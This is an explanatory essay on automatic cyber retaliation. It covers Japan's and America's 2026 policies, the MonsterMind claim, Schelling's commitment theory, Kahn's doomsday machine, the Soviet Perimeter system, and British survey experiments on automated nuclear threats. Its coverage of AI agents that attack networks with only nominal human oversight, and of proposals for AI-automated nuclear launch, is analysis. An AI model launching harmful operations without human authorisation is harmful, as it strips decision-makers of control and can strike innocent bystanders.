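# Automatic cyber retaliation: deterrent commitment or escalation trap?

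## What is automatic cyber retaliation, and does any state have it?

Automatic cyber retaliation is a response to a cyberattack that a machine launches when preset conditions are met, without a human order at that moment, and that does harm outside the defender's own networks. A cyberattack here means an operation that uses computer networks to break into, disrupt or damage someone else's systems, such as locking a hospital out of its patient records. Normally, government officials investigate such an attack, argue over who did it, and then choose a protest, sanctions, criminal charges, an operation of their own or no response. An automatic system would skip this deliberation and follow rules that people wrote beforehand, including the trigger, which is the set of observations that makes the system respond.

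Supporters of automatic retaliation want attackers to know in advance that no hesitant minister can call off the reply. The American strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme form of this idea, a doomsday machine that would respond to an attack with unstoppable, catastrophic destruction. Critics fear that an automatic reply could hit the wrong party or trigger another country's automatic reply before anyone can step in.

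### The terms of the argument

Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack. Deterrence by denial does this by making an attack unlikely to succeed. For example, a bank that patches its software quickly, backs up its data and filters hostile traffic gives a thief little reason to try. Deterrence by punishment does it by threatening to retaliate afterwards. The FBI practises a version of this in which people control every step. Its cyber strategy of September 2026 includes a plan to "impose cost" on adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy*. Brett Leatherman, head of the bureau's Cyber Division, said that agents arrest and extradite the people they can reach, and go after the servers, money and tools of those they cannot.

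A threat of punishment deters attackers only if they believe the defender will carry it out. The stronger that belief, the more credible the threat. Cyber attackers have some reason to doubt such threats, since the victim may never learn who attacked or may decide that retaliating is too risky. Automatic retaliation is a proposed commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes backing down later either impossible or damaging to the defender.

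Attribution is working out who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. Those can be separate findings. Investigators may trace hostile traffic to a rented server in one country, establish that a criminal gang in a neighbouring country was using it, and still not know whether a government paid the gang. A false flag is an attack that the attackers disguise as someone else's work.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including a move from cyber operations to armed force. A state that loses a few files to an attack and deletes a few of the attacker's files in return has not necessarily escalated. Shutting down a port in response would be escalation, and firing a missile would be a greater escalation.

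### Blocking, disabling and punishing

"Automatic response" covers very different acts, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Suppose thousands of hijacked computers flood a country's tax website with requests. A filter at the edge of the tax authority's network recognises the pattern and blocks the traffic in a fraction of a second. Blocking is a form of denial, and it falls outside the definition of automatic retaliation because its direct effects stay inside the defender's own network. If the filter makes a mistake, an honest taxpayer abroad may lose access to one website, but an engineer can restore it. Few people object to automating blocking. In *Fighting AI with AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, Baldoni (2026) argues that governments should authorise limited categories of defensive action in advance, because a defender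 may have to block connections, cancel passwords or isolate a machine almost instantly.

Now suppose the flood takes its instructions from a single server in a data centre abroad. While the attack is still running, the defender breaks into that server and deletes the program that directs it. This is disabling, because the defender has changed something on somebody else's computer, in another country, to stop harm that is under way.

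Finally, suppose that the flood ended last week. The defender's system attributes it to a foreign government's orders and wipes the computers of that government's customs service. The attack is already over, so the only purpose is to punish the state behind it, to deter that state and any others watching. This depends on identifying the right state, because retaliating against the wrong one harms a bystander and leaves the real attacker unpunished.

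The dispute over automatic retaliation is mainly about punishment of this sort. People also disagree about whether disabling belongs with blocking or with punishing. Japan's law on disabling, which came into force on 1 October 2026, has been described in ways that support both views. According to *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む 10月始動「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026), a guide to the law from the Japanese technology site @IT, officials expect to delete malicious programs or change settings so that the attacker loses access to the server, but not to destroy the server. That seems closer to blocking. But TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reported that a senior government figure spoke of striking first and told reporters that the new power was the cyber equivalent of an "enemy base strike capability", the Japanese phrase for the ability to hit military sites on foreign soil.

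The milder reading has some merit. Someone who disables a server needs to know which machine is doing the damage but not who is behind it, which avoids one of the hardest parts of attribution. The owner of a hijacked server may even be glad to be rid of the intruder's software.

But the server's owner has not agreed to anything, and neither has the country where the server stands. According to Baldoni, a defender may act at machine speed on systems it controls, but needs a government's authorisation to enter the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country. Japan would ordinarily have to enter foreign systems, since its police traced 99.4 per cent of the attack-related traffic they observed in 2024 to foreign internet addresses, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), an official overview of the legislation by Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. From an address, investigators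 can identify the last machine in a chain, which they would have to break into, but they learn little about where the attacker is. The company Recorded Future, in *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), therefore warns hosting firms that they may encounter government action against malicious systems on their equipment.

The Japanese law blurs the category further by allowing officials to act on signs of a coming attack, before any damage. The target can therefore be a server that appears about to attack, as well as one that is still attacking. An attacker with several servers can also carry on from another one, as @IT points out too. To stop the attack, a defender may then have to enter many foreign machines in quick succession, which makes automation tempting.

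### Approving, cancelling, or neither

The degree of human control is separate from the kind of response. In the earlier example of the foreign server, an alarm might go off at three in the morning.

In one design, the software prepares the operation but launches it only if the duty officer approves. In another, the software counts down ten minutes and strikes unless the officer cancels. In a third, no human makes the decision. The software strikes as soon as the alarm is raised, and the officer learns of it afterward from the log. People in the field often describe the human in these designs as "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", respectively.

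A system that strikes unless an officer cancels is still automatic by the definition used here, because nobody orders the strike. If the officer fails to respond because they are asleep, confused, or cut off by the attack, the system strikes anyway, whereas a system that needs approval does not.

Human discretion means a real power at the time of the event to decide whether and how to retaliate. Whether an officer who can cancel retaliation during a countdown retains it depends on how long the countdown lasts, what evidence appears on the screen, whether the officer could choose a milder response, and how wrongly cancelling would affect the officer's career. A ten-second countdown gives the officer only a nominal veto. Human approval can also become nominal if one person has to approve several hundred recommendations in a shift.

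The phrase "human in the loop" can obscure how much a system does without human approval. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the US Army's Cyber Command, described its growing number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. He said their missions were to operate and secure the network, defend it, and attack. "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," he said, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported. Eubank also said that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and that his staff decide task by task what the agents may do alone. A daily check is no substitute for approving an act that takes only a second, and in the reported remarks he did not specify which kind of control applies to which mission. He did indicate that the Army expects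 to give the agents more freedom gradually, as they prove reliable.

### MonsterMind

The best-known claim that a state was building a system to strike back automatically dates from August 2014. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who had leaked a large store of its secret documents in 2013, gave an interview in Moscow to James Bamford, a journalist who had written about the agency for many years. The resulting *Wired* article, *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World* (Bamford, 2014), contained the first public mention of a program code-named MonsterMind.

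The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the central passage the next day in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), as one of the article's two notable revelations. According to that passage, MonsterMind's software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated the start of a known or suspected foreign cyberattack, and would automatically block the attack from entering the country. Bamford wrote that similar programs had existed for decades, but he presented MonsterMind as new because it would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". The article called the program "in the works", as The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* noted at the time.

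Snowden's main objection was that attackers can spoof traffic, making it appear to come from somewhere else. They commonly route their operations through other countries, so the machine that seems to be attacking may belong to an innocent party. He imagined someone in China making an attack look Russian. "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital," he told Bamford, and asked what would happen next.

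He also objected on privacy grounds. To spot incoming attacks, he argued, the NSA would first have to gain secret access to virtually all private communications reaching people in the United States from abroad. Any automatic trigger meant to catch attacks at a national border has to monitor the traffic that crosses it. Japan has faced the same problem much more publicly. TV Asahi reported that the government's plan to collect and analyse communications data has raised worries about the constitutional secrecy of communications. According to Recorded Future, those powers take effect in November 2027, about a year after the power to disable servers.

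The NSA declined to discuss the specifics, neither confirming nor denying them. A spokeswoman, Vanee Vines, said only that Snowden should discuss the matter with the Justice Department and come home to face the charges against him.

The claim that the software would automatically counterattack rests on Snowden's word alone. Bamford relied on him for it, and the later accounts by the Monitor and Schneier both relayed Bamford. Snowden had inside experience of the agency's work, so his claim deserves to be taken seriously, and the other capabilities he described, automatic detection and blocking, would have been unremarkable in 2014.

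The passage that Schneier quotes also doesn't describe what "firing back" would have involved. Snowden's hospital example suggests that the system would have disabled, or done something worse to, whichever machine the attack seemed to come from, without human involvement. That is different from identifying a hostile government and punishing it after the event. So even if Snowden was right in every detail, MonsterMind is weak evidence that any state has automated punishment.

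In the same interview, Snowden said an intelligence officer had told him that NSA hackers tried in 2012 to plant spying software in a central router of a large Syrian internet provider. By this account, they accidentally broke the router and cut Syria off from the internet. The story is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the MonsterMind claim. It illustrates how badly an operation on a foreign machine can go wrong even with people in charge, and a program could repeat such an accident faster.

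### Who gives the order in 2026

Governments' public statements about cyber operations abroad concern which humans may authorise them. Since 2018, the United States has tended to move that authority to lower levels and, lately, to involve private companies in the operations.

In August 2018, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which delegated authority for operations by US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* reports that the Defense Department could then begin a cyber operation without first asking the White House. This is a form of pre-delegation, in which a lower-level human commander receives authority in advance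 and can use it without asking again. It removed a layer of approval, but a person still gave the order. The Biden administration later opened a review of the directive, so its 2018 terms show the kind of delegation the US government has been willing to make but may not be the rules in force now.

The newest American policy, which Baldoni discussed for CEPA in September 2026, is set out in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August. It creates a program in which vetted American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the computer systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and give written approval and direction before a company acts. They cannot approve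 an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its orders, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it at once.

All this is close to the opposite of automatic retaliation. The memorandum tells officials to use automation to streamline parts of the program where appropriate, so software might assemble the file on a target, but the requirement for written approval would still apply.

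The program is also aimed at criminals rather than states, which takes it further from the disputed case, but one clause blurs that distinction. It tells officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under a government's direction unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that secretly works for a foreign intelligence service could become a lawful target by default, and that service might not see the operation as a police matter. Critics had already raised the problem of attribution by late November. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* argues that attribution techniques remain underdeveloped and that participating companies would put their own systems and data at serious risk.

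DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that by early September Pentagon officials had previewed a new cyber strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI. That emphasis is compatible with any of the three degrees of human control, so the preview does not show who would give the order.

Japan's "active cyber defence" policy involves many people in the decision to act against an attacker. When the government learns of an attack or an imminent one, officials discuss whether to disable the server responsible, and take the question to the National Security Council if necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*, a report from the Kyodo agency. The prime minister chairs that council. The council's operating guidelines for the new power, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025),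 describe a typical case as a campaign in which one actor repeatedly attacks the same organisations or sectors, using the same methods, over some period. The council deliberates on a response policy for such a campaign, a process that probably could not keep pace with a single intrusion.

The people who carry out the measure are also specific individuals. The text of the amendments to the police law, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, requires the head of the National Police Agency to designate officers who have the necessary knowledge and skill. Police are to handle most attacks, and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, join them in grave cases that touch on national security, as Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* explained on the day the law took effect. (Reports differ on whether the police could start that day. @IT says that only the military's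 powers began on 1 October, with those of the police to follow by November.)

A more important disagreement concerns the independent commission that oversees the scheme. Kyodo reported that the commission gives final permission for each measure. Jiji Press' *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program* says that the commission will assess whether the government's actions were appropriate, which sounds like a review after the fact. Such a review could not stop an operation, only discourage the next one. On both accounts, though, a person decides to enter the foreign server. The government was still presenting the policy as a tougher line on 28 October, when Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, reported that it planned to respond to a rise in attacks by shutting down the computers they came from.

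No state appears to have publicly admitted to having a system that automatically punishes another state. The closest policies in the official record of 2026 are American and Japanese, and both require a human decision before any operation on a foreign machine. The lack of an admission is weak evidence that no such system exists, because the American program's operating procedures must conform to a classified annex, and the public learned of MonsterMind only because a former contractor talked about it.

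## Why would giving up the choice make a threat more believable?

Retaliating cannot undo a cyberattack, and it may invite a second one, alarm allies and reveal a secret route into the attacker's network. Ministers who weigh only future consequences may well decide not to retaliate. An attacker who can predict this has little reason to fear punishment, however often the government has promised it. Automatic retaliation moves the decision to before the attack, when the threat can still deter the attacker, and stops anyone from reconsidering it afterwards.

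### A game in two steps

A simple game shows the problem. An attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to retaliate. The attacker gains 4 from an attack but loses 10 if the victim retaliates, which leaves it at −6. The victim loses 5 from the attack and another 3 if it retaliates.

| What happens | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 4 | −5 |
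| Attack, then retaliation | −6 | −8 |

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, from the last decision to the first. Once attacked, the victim gets −5 by doing nothing and −8 by retaliating, so it does nothing. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking gets it 4 and holding off gets it 0. Both sides know the victim could hurt the attacker badly, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the victim would have no reason to retaliate afterward.

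Now give the victim a machine that answers any attack with probability q, and take away the victim's say in the matter. The attacker gets −6 with probability q and 4 with probability 1 − q. Its average result from attacking is

4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q

which drops below 0, the result of not attacking, once q is greater than 0.4. A machine that fires 41 times in a hundred therefore deters this attacker. The punishment is no heavier than before and the victim is no stronger. The only change is that nobody will ask the victim what it wants after the attack.

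Firing never helps the machine's owner. If an attack comes anyway, an owner whose machine is certain to fire ends up at −8, while an owner without one ends up at −5. But the owner decides whether to switch the machine on before any attack, when switching it on means the attacker stays away (0) and leaving it off means the attacker strikes (−5). The owner can therefore gain by committing in advance to a response that would leave it worse off if carried out.

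The game assumes, in the machine's favor, that the attacker knows about it and that it never fires without an attack or at the wrong party. The game doesn't specify where q comes from. The designers might build in a random chance that the machine won't fire, the machine might be unreliable, or the attacker might doubt that it exists. Only the attacker's estimate of q affects the decision to attack, so a bluff would work as well as a real machine for as long as the attacker believed it.

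### The advantage of having no way out

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He gave the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer simply says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. His stated limit is now real, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

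Many threats are believable even if the person making them can still back out. A shopkeeper who warns that he will match a rival's price cut would want to do so anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that the person making them would not want to carry out, before or after the event. That person may still want to be bound to act, because the threat itself can achieve his purpose, and if it does, he never has to carry it out. "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," he wrote. The same is true in the two-step game, where a machine with a q of 1 never fires, provided the attacker understands the numbers. If q is only 0.3, the machine does not deter attacks, and it retaliates against three in ten of them.

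He borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe what a commitment does. Before a collision, one party often loses the power to prevent it before the other does, and the party who still can has the "last clear chance". If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver realises it, the other driver has to give way. Switching on a retaliation machine puts an attacker in the other driver's position, because only the attacker can then prevent the exchange.

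Some of his examples are still familiar, such as truck signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock, and time locks on bank vaults. A robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who cannot open the vault. These devices are easy to understand, but unlike a time lock, a machine that retaliates can cause harm even when it works as designed.

Schelling acknowledged that binding oneself can fail. It sacrifices flexibility needlessly unless the other side sees and understands the commitment, which is hard to achieve with secret cyber weapons. Someone may also be able to undo the commitment, as the seller of the house could by finding the third party and paying him to call off the bet. Similarly, if a minister can switch off the retaliation machine, an attacker can hope to frighten or persuade the minister into doing so, and the bargaining that the machine was supposed to end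 begins again.

The other side may also have committed itself first. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post who each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives. Their demands are incompatible and neither can back down, so there is no sale. A threat does not deter someone who can no longer change course, and only guarantees that both sides suffer. A retaliation machine would therefore not deter an attacker who had already released a self-spreading program and could not recall it.

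A state that expects to face the same adversary again can also make its threats believable without giving up the choice, by pointing to the value of keeping its word, as Schelling noted. In the two-step game, retaliating lowers the victim's payoff by 3, and suffering another attack would lower it by 5. The victim would therefore have good reason to retaliate if doing so today had a better than 60 per cent chance of preventing one such attack later. The two-step game thus understates how believable human threats are between states that confront each other year after year. However, a state builds a reputation for retaliating only if others can observe both the threat and whether the state carried it out. States conduct many of their cyber operations in secret, so punishing an attacker may do little for a government's reputation.

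### Chicken, lotteries and cliffs

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of nuclear threats, describes a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car, an image it credits to Schelling. If the other driver sees it go, he knows that only he can prevent the crash. But both drivers can do this, and if they do it at the same time, neither can avoid the other.

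The most certain threat may not always be the best one, and Schelling (1960) showed why in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He set an adversary's gain from defying the threat without punishment at 1, and its loss if punished at X. The threat deters when the probability of carrying it out is greater than 1/(1 + X). In the two-step game, the attacker loses 6 if punished and gains 4 if not, so X is 6/4, or 1.5, and the formula gives 1/2.5, or 0.4, as before.

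He then added a probability, P, that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size. The message might not get through, or the threatener might have misjudged the adversary. A committed threatener has to carry out a threat that fails, and so should choose the lowest probability of punishment, q, that still deters. If P is 0.1, the owner of a machine that is certain to fire loses an average of 0.1 × (5 + 3), or 0.8. If the machine fires with a probability just above 0.4, the average loss is about 0.1 × (5 + 1.2), or 0.62. Either machine is far better than none, since without one the victim loses 5 every time.

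The two machines look similar because retaliating adds only 3 to this victim's loss. Suppose it added 100, perhaps by starting a war. The machine that is certain to fire would then produce an average loss of 10.5, about twice the loss from putting up with the attack. The machine with q just above 0.4 would lose about 4.5 on average, slightly better than having no machine. If retaliating added 1,000, neither machine would be worth having, even though both deter the attack nine times out of ten. The value of a commitment can depend more on how bad its rare failures are than on how well it deters.

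Schelling pointed out that threatening a punishment with some probability is much the same as threatening a smaller punishment. Leaving the punishment to chance helps someone who has only a grenade and wishes he had tear gas. A state planning cyber retaliation would usually have milder options, such as locking a few accounts instead of shutting down a ministry. In the two-step game, a certain punishment of slightly more than 4 deters as well as a 41 per cent chance of a punishment of 10. So a government that wanted a limited automatic threat could program a small response without risking a large one.

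Schelling called a related tactic the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener does not fully control the odds. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountaineers roped together in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to bring him back. An automatic retaliation system could create a similar danger even if its designers did not intend it, since nobody can be sure how complicated software will respond to unforeseen events. That uncertainty might frighten an attacker, but it would also endanger the system's owner.

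### Tying hands and sinking costs

Leaders have other ways to show they are serious. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he backs down, usually by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking. He sinks costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, that he can't recover whatever he does next.

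The two affect the victim differently in the game. Suppose the victim spends 2 on a large, well-advertised cyber force. After an attack, its payoff is −7 if it does nothing and −10 if it retaliates. Retaliating is still worse by 3, so it still does nothing. The spending can influence an attacker only indirectly. An attacker that was unsure how much the victim cared may reason that an indifferent state would have kept its money.

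Suppose instead that the victim's leader has publicly promised to retaliate, and that breaking the promise would lose the leader support worth 4. Doing nothing is now worth −9 and retaliating −8, so the leader retaliates. Fearon found that leaders in his model generally did better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands also created a greater risk of war, because a leader who cannot back down will sometimes face an opponent who will not back down either.

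An automatic system combines the two. The money spent building it is a sunk cost, and switching it on ties the owner's hands more tightly than a promise would, because the owner could still break a promise and accept the penalty. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the other side unsure of what would be rational, and appearing irrational. A machine with no off switch is an example of the first, and a leader's public promise is an example of the second.

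Even so, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people still have to design an automatic launch system, activate it and, depending on how it works, refrain from overriding it. Leaders may be reluctant to do that because they dislike giving up control and fear what might follow. An attacker who used to wonder whether the victim would retaliate may now wonder whether the victim really switched the system on. That doubt may be smaller, since switching on a system in peacetime is easier than retaliating in a crisis.

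### Why Kahn rejected the doomsday machine

Herman Kahn took this logic to its extreme to show what was wrong with it. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he imagined a doomsday machine buried deep underground and able to destroy all human life. Sensors across the United States would feed data to a computer, which would set off the machine if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory.

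Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable (impossible for an enemy to get around), persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on most of these. Nothing could be more frightening. An enemy could not escape the response by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines, and the threat would be easy to understand. Kahn imagined a price of around ten billion dollars, which was modest for a great power's main defence, and he assumed for the sake of argument that accidents would be very rare.

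The doomsday machine fails on control because, if deterrence breaks down, everybody dies and nobody has a chance to intervene. Kahn insisted on considering that case, however unlikely it may be. In the earlier arithmetic, the loss would be so large that no plausible reduction in the risk of attack could make up for it.

Kahn's objection is weaker for a machine that wipes the computers of a foreign customs service, because the damage is far smaller and a government could apologise for a mistaken attack and pay for the repairs. But a cyber machine does worse than Kahn's on several of his other tests. It is much less frightening. It isn't inexorable, because an attacker may be able to avoid it by working through somebody else's server. It is also probably more prone to accidents, because its trigger has to pick out one hostile operation among millions of unusual events on a network, while Kahn's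 only has to count nuclear explosions.

### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, that people often compare to Kahn's machine. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once the system was activated, it used a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred the authority to launch nuclear weapons to a lower-level official operating it from a protected bunker.

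Perimeter therefore automated only the handover of launch authority to its crew, who could still have refused to launch. This makes it a form of pre-delegation activated by a machine, not automatic retaliation as defined here. Some version of it may still be in service.

Perimeter also addressed a different problem from the one in the two-step game. The victim in the game can retaliate but would rather not, whereas Soviet leaders worried that an American first strike would kill them before they could give the order. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article in the online defence magazine *War on the Rocks*, calls Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system for that reason (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Perimeter is therefore a limited precedent for cyber retaliation, because a cyberattack might cut a government's communications for a time but would rarely kill everyone who could decide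 on a response.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in the same magazine in 2019. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond to a first strike, and that an attacker might cripple the president's nuclear command system before he could use it. Their remedy, which they conceded might seem unfathomable, was "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", as quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz.

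Few scholars have taken their side. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could make nuclear forces more stable in other ways, but they still wanted a human in the loop for any decision to use the weapons, because an accountable person should make such a grave moral choice. That objection would remain even if the software improved. Other critics expect the software to fail, because engineers have almost no data from real nuclear wars to train or test it on, and because hackers might interfere with it. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command.

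In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend dealing with the fear of a first strike in another way, by making nuclear forces better able to survive one. A state with such forces has less reason to automate their use. This answers much of Lowther and McGiffin's case, because a country that can still retaliate later doesn't have to decide within minutes. But missiles that survive on a submarine are of little use if nobody with the authority to order a launch is alive and able to reach the crew. A state can also address that danger without letting a computer decide, by naming successors and adding communication links.

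### Testing the idea on MPs and the public

Schelling and Kahn argued from logic and hypothetical examples. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether people find a threat more believable when it is automated. *International Organization* published the results in January 2026.

Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the NATO operation. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's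 order, and in the automated version the system was already switched on.

The researchers then measured the threat's credibility by asking participants for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They also asked whether participants would support Britain joining the strikes, to see whether the threat would make them back down.

In the first experiment, 800 members of the public took part, and about half read each version. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. A group of 117 Members of Parliament later read this milder wording too. Because that group was so small, each MP responded to both versions, in random order.

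| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | In that direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
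| Did it make accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those facing the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those facing the threat that Putin controlled. Yet between 42 and 47 per cent, depending on the version, supported crossing it despite the threat. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz describe shifts of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest".

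The results for the public and the MPs are hard to reconcile. If automation works by making a threat more credible, people should believe the threat more and back down as a result. The second public sample found the automated threat more credible but did not clearly back down more, while the MPs backed down more without finding it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that an MP could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to the unprecedented automated launch system. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The nine-point difference in a group of 117 amounts to ten or eleven MPs, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on that result until someone repeats it.

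The first experiment also suggests that belief in the punishment was only part of the explanation. According to a footnote in Schwartz and Horowitz's earlier version, perceived credibility accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to back down. Fear of an accident may explain some of the rest. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line. That fear may be useful to a leader engaged in nuclear blackmail, like the climber's shuffle towards the edge. It is less useful for ordinary deterrence, because people who expect a launch whether or not NATO holds back have less reason to support holding back.

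The earlier version of the study also found signs that explicit nuclear threats can backfire. It compared them with a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. After an explicit threat, automated or not, members of the public saw Russia as more dangerous, were more willing to raise defence spending significantly, and were less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automating the threat produced no significant further change. The backlash seems to come from the open threat of nuclear war, which already alarmed people so much that automating it added little.

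Making the threat explicit also accounted for much of the gain in credibility. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. A leader can therefore make a threat considerably more believable by stating it plainly, without automating retaliation.

### From Estonia to cyberspace

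These experiments give the commitment argument some support it previously lacked. At least in a nuclear crisis, some people respond to the removal of human control as Schelling's reasoning predicts. The effect on credibility also held in the second public sample, where the text no longer ruled out an override, which suggests that a commitment may not have to be absolute to make a threat more credible.

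The experiments provide much less evidence about cyber threats. Participants did not have to work out whether the machine existed, because they read in the story that it did. They imagined themselves as the target of a nuclear threat in a single crisis, whereas a state that wants to deter cyberattacks has to influence foreign officials who may plan many intrusions a year. If the MPs backed down because they could not rule out a nuclear catastrophe, there is no particular reason to expect officials to do the same when the threat is only to their government's computers. Schwartz and Horowitz leave it to future research whether their findings extend to conventional weapons, or to long-term deterrence outside a crisis. The only link they draw to cyberspace is a suggestion that automation might make it more credible that a state would answer a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

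Automation can also add less credibility to a cyber threat than to a nuclear one. A human threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. Punishing a cyberattack with another cyberattack is seldom that dangerous, so a human threat to do it is already more believable in that respect. And removing the minister from the decision does not deter attackers who expect the victim never to identify them.

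In his 2011 article *Cyberdeterrence between Nation-States*, Jonathan Solomon tried to apply Schelling's ideas to computer networks. He accepted that a defender could gain credibility by setting up visible mechanisms that would force its leaders to act, but he observed that Schelling had assumed a state would know who had attacked it. Satellites and radar can trace a ballistic missile to its launch point, and an armoured brigade that crosses a border will soon be identified. The attacker would also have been obvious in the British experiments' scenario. If missiles had struck Russian troops in Estonia, Moscow would not have needed an investigation to know that NATO was responsible.

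## Can an adversary see the threat and believe it will work?

Unlike the participants in the British experiments, a real attacker has to learn that a retaliation machine exists, usually from its owner, and decide whether to believe the claim. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a doomsday machine. The Soviet ambassador reveals it only after a rogue American general has ordered a nuclear attack. Strangelove, the US president's scientific adviser, complains that the whole point of such a machine "is lost, if you keep it a secret".

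The film's Soviet leaders could have announced their machine without weakening it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, argue that revealing many modern weapons would weaken them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some capabilities may fail as soon as they become known. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

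### Weapons that disclosure ruins

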